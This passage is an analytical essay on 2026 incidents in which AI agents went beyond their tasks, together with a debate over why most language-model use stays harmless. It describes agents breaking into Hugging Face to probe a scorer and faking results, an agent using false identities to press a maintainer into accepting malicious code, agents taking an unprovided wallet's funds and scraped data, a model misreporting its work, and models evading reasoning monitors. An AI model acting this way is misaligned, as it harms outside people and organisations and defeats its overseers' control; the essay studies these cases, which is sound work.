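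Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that many had several motives. Of the 100, 97 had written of wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 also hoped for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, though the two were hard to tell apart. Early accounts gave a simpler motive, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass.

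The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI used no scorer that read the records, so an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag. This mistake makes the attack better evidence of forecasting than a successful cheat would have been. Agents that habitually submitted whatever looked like the right answer would have submitted the flag on the first day. These agents held back a correct answer because they predicted that it would fail, and they worked for days on a plan that made sense only if the prediction was true. Earlier training may have made them wary of scorers in general, but their beliefs about this one came from a paper they read during the task.

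Some agents also abandoned plans when they judged them unlikely to help. One had prepared a hidden script that would report on the scorer after the agent submitted its answer. It first estimated a more than 10% chance that its planned tampering would spoil its own result, then perhaps more than 20%. It thought the tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases, and it deleted the script minutes before submitting. An agent that coordinated much of the work had hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the programs in the test. It appeared to lose interest in the attack when the other agents found none.

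Other agents reasoned far less carefully. Many had no clear account of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, beyond the chance of finding something useful. Hundreds changed course soon after one agent announced a breakthrough. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. These agents may have joined in more out of habit than because of a plan of their own.

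### How far the plan reached beyond computing

An agent that attacks a company's servers to pass a hacking test has gone well beyond its task, but it has stayed within the domain of hacking. Nearly all the knowledge the attack required was about computers. The rest was about the minds of others, or something like minds.

The agents reasoned about what their examiner would read, what it would take as proof of cheating and what a convincing false record would look like. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them small tests of the technique. In the reasoning that the investigators saw, the agents directed this tampering at the automated scorer, not at people. They rarely wrote about hiding from humans, although one submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

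The agents also learned to recruit one another for experiments that would teach the group about the scorer but probably ruin the result of the agent that ran them. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, told them that their own chances were gone, and pressed them to keep their promises. One reluctant agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. Such persuasion has little to do with software, but the recruits were copies of the same two models as the recruiters, and it is presumably easier to guess what persuades a copy of oneself than what persuades a stranger.

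In one case, an agent that could send email considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the other agents to consent or veto. One of them, which had earlier found the way into Hugging Face, vetoed the message as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied.

The agents knew what they could do with email, like a planner that knows what the telephone can do in the earlier worked example, but they didn't use it because they gave enough weight to not disturbing people. The same agents did not stop themselves from breaking into a company, because they gave too little weight to avoiding that. As with the two planners in the example, someone who saw only that no email was sent could not tell whether the agents had thought of sending one.

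Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, although Fortune suggested that they may not have considered it cheating. One agent noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided, "We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but found none that did.

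The share of agents that attacked depends on which agents one counts. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total, but most agents never found the message board, so this figure reflects opportunity as well as willingness. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. These agents had already gone looking for a way to cheat and could see hundreds of others attacking, so their rate would be a poor guide to how one agent behaves alone.

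The findings about motive deserve some caution. The investigators had six days and more text than they could read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. They did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They also could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions.

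### False identities

The plan that involved people the most came to light two weeks later at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had set agents a security challenge on a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

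In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers and used several false identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent files and messages to other people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused to accept the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

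This plan did combine different domains. Writing the code took knowledge of software, and getting it approved took some understanding of what persuades a maintainer, including that several apparent strangers are more convincing than one. The agent also had to anticipate what the maintainer would think if he looked at its earlier posts. It used that understanding of people to solve a puzzle about computers, as in the example of the call to Lee Sedol's bedroom. Scientific American reports that AISI called this incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

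Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not forbidden deception either, because it had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it normally did to measure what a model can do. A mistake in the prompt also led the agent in some runs to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

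AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its conduct reveals little about whether it would knowingly deceive a person. Either way, the plan required the agent to understand the same things, and the maintainer was no safer, because the messages were the same.

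Imitation is a serious alternative explanation for the Mythos 5 agent's plan. In a case that came to light in 2024, unknown attackers had spent years gaining control of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and several accounts that were probably false had pressed its overworked maintainer to accept help. Programmers discussed the affair at length online, so a recent model has very likely read about it. The agent may have taken the outline of its plan from there, but it still had to adapt the plan to a different project and different people, and respond when someone objected, which it could not have copied. Copying the outline also doesn't rule out that the agent chose it because it would help reach its goal.

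Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), since both of Sol's actions came from the same run. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The 21% figure probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would begin such an effort by itself.

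A comparison between models also has to separate willingness from skill, as measures of goal-directedness are designed to do. Suppose two models each attempt a forbidden attack in 30% of runs. If the weaker model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90%, they would complete the attack in 6% and 27% of runs respectively, even though they are equally inclined to attack. AISI's count avoids part of this problem because it includes failed attempts.

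### Hospital beds, a wallet and a murder tip

Further cases have emerged from the developers' own records, and most of them stayed within computing. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 15 October, India's computer emergency team, Cert-In, warned that models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached the business records of Indian organisations. According to *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* in The Indian Express, one agent doing research with data from an American company ended up inside the systems of an Indian firm that worked for that company. None of the affected organisations had noticed, and the developers discovered every case in internal reviews.

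OpenAI had publicly listed 19 such incidents by mid-October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a model that downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site had refused its request. The subject was medical, but the model needed no medical knowledge to take the data. Questions about whether this was ethical appeared several times in its written reasoning, and the model continued each time.

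Another model, from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, needed to make a payment to complete a task, so it used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its plan connected two domains, since it recognised that money would remove a technical obstacle. It also reasoned about ownership, arguing that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because the wallet's details were public and someone could steal the money at any time. The argument is poor, but the model would have had no reason to make it unless it had foreseen an objection.

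A third incident, by contrast, is more naturally explained by learned habit than by pursuit of the task's goal. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes an agent that knew it was not allowed to use the web and turned to outside services to reach it. The agent kept developing this method after finding another way to answer the question, and even after the task was over. If it had broken the rule only to finish its task, it would have stopped once the task no longer required it. In this it resembles the maze-solving model that picked up keys when there was no door.

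According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form that they had been told not to submit, and obtained data from a state website without paying. Police work is about as far from software as an agent's actions have gone. But the article gives no reason for the tip, and an action in a distant domain is evidence of cross-domain planning only if the agent took it to reach a goal. The agent might instead have mistaken an exercise for a real crime, or been submitting forms indiscriminately.

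Incident reports often lack such details. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. Half took at least 70 days to appear. Nobody has published how many runs went by without an incident, so the list can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur.

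### Faulty tests and rewarded cheating

Many of these cases began with a task that the agent could not complete honestly, or believed it could not. The people who set the tests are partly at fault, but the earlier inequality also predicts that an agent is more likely to cheat when its task is impossible. Suppose an agent will break the rules only if doing so raises its probability of success by more than 0.30, and a forbidden plan would succeed with probability 0.70. If an honest attempt would succeed with probability 0.60, cheating adds only 0.10, and the agent stays within the rules. If the honest attempt cannot succeed, cheating adds 0.70, and the agent breaks them. A faulty test can therefore reveal that an agent's reluctance to cheat is weak without having caused that weakness. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks, such as finding a document that no longer exists.

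Unclear instructions may explain part of AISI's case, where the prompt did not mention deceiving people, and may explain the chess games. They do not explain the attack on Hugging Face, where the instructions specified the only acceptable method and the agents discussed that restriction at length.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in an essay that Forlini quotes, puts more weight on training, arguing that there is reason to believe OpenAI's agents had been rewarded for successful cheating. If the scoring program doesn't detect a cheat, it gives the usual reward, and training makes similar cheats more likely. In the hospital data case, the automated grader marked some of the model's answers as correct and did not consistently flag how the model had obtained them. On this account, an agent could develop a tendency to take shortcuts without any forecasting, just as spiders evolved to build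 good webs.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz instead sees early forms of instrumental convergence in OpenAI's reports, with models getting round restrictions because doing so helps them complete the assigned task, even when the user obviously doesn't want them to. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

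The two explanations are compatible. Reward for undetected cheating could explain why the agents were so ready to look for a cheat, but it does much less to explain the particular actions they took. Training had presumably never rewarded an agent for attacking Hugging Face to study a scorer that did not exist, or for using invented people to argue with that maintainer. To choose those actions, the agents had to work out what each step would achieve, or at least adapt a plan they had read about to new facts.

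Researchers could measure how much of the behaviour depends on such forecasts by changing what the agent has to gain. They could run solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task, tell some agents that the scorer ignores their records, or check whether an agent keeps breaking the rule after it finishes. The behaviour should persist through most of these changes if it is a habit, but not if it is a plan. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for investigations of this general kind. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones examined, preferably by independent researchers, to find out what motives lay behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives.

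## If language models reason across domains, why has most of their use been harmless?

Hundreds of millions of people use language models to draft letters, fix spreadsheets and find recipes. Nobody has published the rate of serious incidents, but the break-ins and false identities of 2026 seem to be a tiny part of that use. A critic can therefore argue that developers have built general systems and connected them to tools, and that the predicted behaviour has mostly not followed.

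How much this harmless use weakens the argument depends on what the argument predicted. The wiki Arbital describes strategic awareness and cross-domain consequentialism as the threshold at which people "might need to start thinking about" a system's off-switch. Problems can begin at that threshold, but crossing it does not imply that disaster must follow or that most conversations with the system will go badly. Arbital adds that people may need to have solved a problem by the time a system crosses the threshold, so they should start work before then.

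The critic still has grounds for objection, because the wiki predicts without qualification that such a system would resist being switched off. Today's models know that they are programs and can plan, yet they usually let people stop them. But the wiki specifies "enough" strategic awareness, so one could reply that today's models don't yet have it. A commenter on the page complains that Yudkowsky switches between describing extremely powerful agents and describing agents that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The record of these models is directly relevant if the main difficulties arise with the uneven agents, but much less relevant if they arise only with the extremely powerful ones.

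Some of this harmless use is easy to explain. In the worked example about Go, the midnight call was worth making because it raised the chance of winning. A phone call would not help with writing a recipe, so even an unscrupulous planner would simply answer the question. Good behaviour needs explaining only on tasks where a plan outside the task would have helped. People offer four main explanations, which are compatible with one another but lead to different predictions as models improve.

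### Training shapes character

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offers one explanation in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He rejects the idea that models will do only what their developers trained them to do, because models have already shown obsessions, flattery, laziness, deception and blackmail. But he also rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. In his account of that claim, developers train a model on many goals, gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and so the model learns to seek power everywhere, including in the real world.

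Amodei thinks this view treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. It assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his account, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from the human writing it first learns to predict. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a goal from scratch. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, a model that imitates people rarely proposes the midnight call because few people would make one.

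In an online discussion of the essay, a defender of Amodei's position contrasts "shaped cognition" with reasoning purely from consequences. A programming agent that reasons purely from consequences searches for the actions most likely to get the software written, and taking over the world is one of them. A shaped agent has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It might find no flaw in the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, just as a person can accept that an argument is sound and remain unmoved. People reason in both ways. Reaching the Moon requires planning from consequences, but experts in established fields mostly see the right move at once. The defender thinks language models rely mainly on shaped cognition and might continue to do so as they become more general, but would not want anyone to build such a system on the strength of this argument.

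One critic replies that it doesn't matter how current models think, because planning from consequences is so powerful that a system without it will be too weak for the most ambitious work. Even if someone does build a strong system without it, the critic argues, someone else can build a stronger one with it. The first claim is unproven, and the shaped programming agent is a plausible counterexample for ordinary work. The second is harder to answer, because it could be true even if every model Anthropic makes has a good character. But it concerns reckless competitors and doesn't contradict Amodei's description of current models.

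Another critic says that single-mindedness is no hidden assumption, because people have argued for it at length. An agent with several values may still behave single-mindedly once it has plenty of resources. Suppose an agent divides *R* units of resources between two goals, giving *x* to one and *y* to the other. The value of each goal levels off at 1, but at different speeds:

U = (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − 1/(1 + y)), where x + y = R.

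At the best division, an extra unit adds the same value whichever goal receives it, so e^(−x) = 1/(1 + y)². With 10 units, the agent gives about 3.9 to the first goal and 6.1 to the second. With 1,000 units, it gives about 14 to the first and 986 to the second. The first goal's share falls from 39% to 1.4%, although the agent's values haven't changed.

The calculation assumes an agent that maximises a fixed sum of values, and Amodei doubts that models do this. The neglected goal also receives more in absolute terms than before, so people who depend on it are worse off only if the agent takes resources they already had. The example still shows that a complicated character is not enough for safety, because behaviour that looks balanced on a small scale may look very different on a large one.

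Amodei expects models to develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and he does not claim that character makes them safe. He expects some of these behaviours to be persistent and some to be destructive. If a model has 1,000 strange tendencies, pursues 2% of them persistently, and 5% of those are destructive, it has one dangerous tendency. A more capable model that pursues 20% persistently would have ten, even though its tendencies are no more destructive. Amodei expects persistence to grow because longer tasks require it.

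In his examples, a model might imitate the rebellious computers of science fiction, take a moral rule to a horrifying extreme, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. It might also seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, rather than as a means to some other goal. If he is right, failures should be odd and diverse and depend heavily on how developers trained the model, whereas the critics would expect failures to grow more alike as models improve, because the same few strategies help with most goals.

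### Not yet general in the sense that matters

Some people who expect advanced AI to be very dangerous agree that today's language models are fairly safe, but don't find this reassuring. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) accepts the evidence that language models don't secretly plot. He rejects the usual conclusion that the old fears were mistaken, because those fears were about systems that can model the world and act on it as humans do, and he thinks language models are not such systems. He writes that studying gorillas' brains would not teach anyone how to win a moral argument against a human.

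On this view, the same limit keeps language models both safe and weak, so "this upper bound on risk is also an upper bound on capability". Developers could make the models a thousand times larger without producing an agent that plots, but the models would also never invent whole new fields of science by themselves. When developers find a way past this limit, they will also remove the protection. Ruthenis worries that the change might look minor. Engineers who have correctly concluded that their models are safe could alter the design, see better results, and never notice that their reasons no longer apply.

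Yudkowsky took a similar view before ChatGPT existed. In a published discussion with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, he described the AI systems of the time as mostly large collections of memorised shallow patterns. That description fitted much less well by 2025, when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. *Foom & Doom 2*, a more recent version of the argument, says it is implausible that language models, especially the earlier ones, are nice only to hide a plot. But it predicts that the real danger will come from a type of AI that nobody has invented yet. That AI would be more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by trial and reward and plans ahead, than like a chatbot, so the good behaviour of chatbots would be a poor guide to how it would behave.

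One reply to Ruthenis is that a model that learns to predict agents' decisions might become an agent itself. Another is that "language model" no longer describes a single kind of system, because developers add images, tools and training by reward. The same commenter agrees that the good behaviour of current systems should not reassure people much. The feared catastrophe requires a complex goal, situations that developers can't simulate and in which a mistake would be catastrophic, and an AI capable of making such a mistake. No system in 2023 met all these conditions, so theories that predict catastrophe also predicted roughly the good behaviour people saw.

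This makes it reasonable to ask whether any record of good behaviour could count against the view. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that general systems are dangerous by default and that they aren't. Let *g* be the probability that today's models are general in the relevant sense, and *h* the probability that dangerous general models would have produced a record as harmless as the actual one. Models that are not general, or not dangerous, would certainly have produced it. After seeing the record, the person should believe that general systems are dangerous with probability

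q / (1 + q), where q = 1 − g + g × h.

Let *h* be 0.1. Someone who is only 5% sure that today's models are general (*g* = 0.05) should lower the probability of danger from 50% to 49%, while someone who is 95% sure should lower it to 13%. Good behaviour alone therefore can't refute the view for someone confident that the models are not general, but evidence of ability can, because it raises *g* and the same record then lowers the probability of danger further.

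Some of the view's predictions about ability have held up poorly. Ruthenis allowed that language models might become general by writing out their reasoning, but thought this would require so much computing power that a different design would become general first. Reasoning models such as GPT-6 Astra have since learned unfamiliar games without instructions. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra's successor is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. He also mentions that someone used Claude to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, though he had not yet examined it.

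Ruthenis could say that the limit still holds even after a correct proof of an old conjecture, because such a proof is not a new field of science. He has argued that a system either is or is not general, and that no test can reliably detect generality before it becomes dangerous. A small discovery might come from combining known ideas. A discovery that required decades of new concepts would prove more, but most people couldn't make one either. These points make his view very hard to refute. Other participants in that discussion doubt that there is a sharp threshold, or suggest that it is so low that AI systems passed it long ago. To keep Ruthenis's view testable, those who hold it would need to name in advance an achievement that would convince them that language models are general.

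### Limited permissions and supervision

A simpler explanation is that people limit how much harm models can do. A chatbot without tools can only return text, which someone then reads. A coding agent often works on a separate copy of the files and needs a person's approval before it deletes anything or spends money. If these limits are the main reason most use has been harmless, harm should rise as people give models more access, even if the models stay the same.

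Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be somewhat safer, but said the danger lies in the planning, since someone could give it the real world as its next hypothetical problem and carry out the answer. Developers do much the same when they put a language model in a loop with tools. The model's harmless record before that is therefore weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

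OpenAI's conduct shows how much it relies on such limits. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. An agent later got through a gap in its network restrictions, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes the company as doubting that the industry has "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer.

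Several of the worst incidents happened where limits were weak, as in the AISI tests with internet access and no misuse filters. These incidents are better evidence that limits prevent harm than companies' precautions, which may reflect exaggerated fears. But limited permissions can't fully explain why most use has been harmless. Many people let agents read their email and change their files, and most of those agents don't use that access against them. Some harm may also have gone unnoticed. Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites.

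If limits explain much of the harmless record, the record is weaker evidence that the models have good character. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that dangerous general models would look harmless 80% of the time (*h* = 0.8) because people would stop them or never give them the chance to do harm. Someone who is 95% sure that today's models are general should then lower the probability of danger from 50% to only 45%, not to 13%. A critic who relies on the harmless record has to show that models had real opportunities to do harm and did not take them.

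Supervision may also get harder. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He thinks monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects monitoring of reasoning to lose its value where it matters most.

### Losing the thread

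Models may also be harmless because they can't keep a harmful plan going. Hägele and colleagues found that models tend to be less consistent in longer attempts. In an essay on wanting, Soares predicts that this protection will disappear as models get better at long tasks.

The protection could disappear faster than ordinary use would suggest. With the earlier 1% chance of losing track at each step, a model finishes a routine task of 20 steps 82% of the time and a harmful plan of 200 steps 13% of the time. If developers reduce that chance to 0.1%, users would see a modest improvement in the routine task, to 98%, but the harmful plan would succeed 82% of the time, about six times as often as before.

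Some harmful plans are short, though. Sending a threatening email takes one step, so poor persistence cannot explain why a model doesn't do it. Poor persistence explains the absence of elaborate plots better than it explains everyday good behavior, which character and limited permissions explain more easily. Amodei accepts that models are becoming more persistent, so he and Soares disagree more about what persistent models will pursue than about the trend itself.

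### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes continued without asking the user for permission, and tried to use outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done.

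Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 10 of every 100 tasks. Five are faults it should work around, such as a broken link, and five are limits it should respect, such as a page it has no permission to open. If the agent gives up at every obstacle, it completes 90 tasks and breaks no rules. If it pushes through every obstacle, it completes all 100 but breaks five rules. To complete 95 and break none, it has to tell faults from limits and stop at the limits. Rewarding it only for finished tasks would not teach it to do that.

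The model gave up less and crossed more boundaries, as one would expect if models' tendency to give up had been protecting people. But this is a single case, and OpenAI had not identified the cause. Supervision also worked, since the company found the problem before the public could use the model. The case is weak evidence on whether models are general in Ruthenis's sense, because a system could exceed its permissions with or without that kind of generality.

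Amodei's explanation still holds as an account of where behaviour comes from. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have acquired a disposition to finish the job, which is how training shapes cognition when it rewards finishing. Nothing in the reports suggests that the model had a goal of gaining power or a lasting plan of its own. OpenAI's remedy also relies on training to shape character. According to Engadget, the company planned to keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour.

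The case counts much more strongly against treating the explanation as a reason for confidence. Before the setback, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The next version was worse, although the company was trying to improve it. Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra had already been less favourable. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that in AISI's simulations, without OpenAI's usual safeguards, GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks far more often than Sol. If character depends on the details of training, a good record with one version is limited evidence about the next.

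OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The worst of the regression had apparently gone, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. Mowshowitz expects alignment tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.
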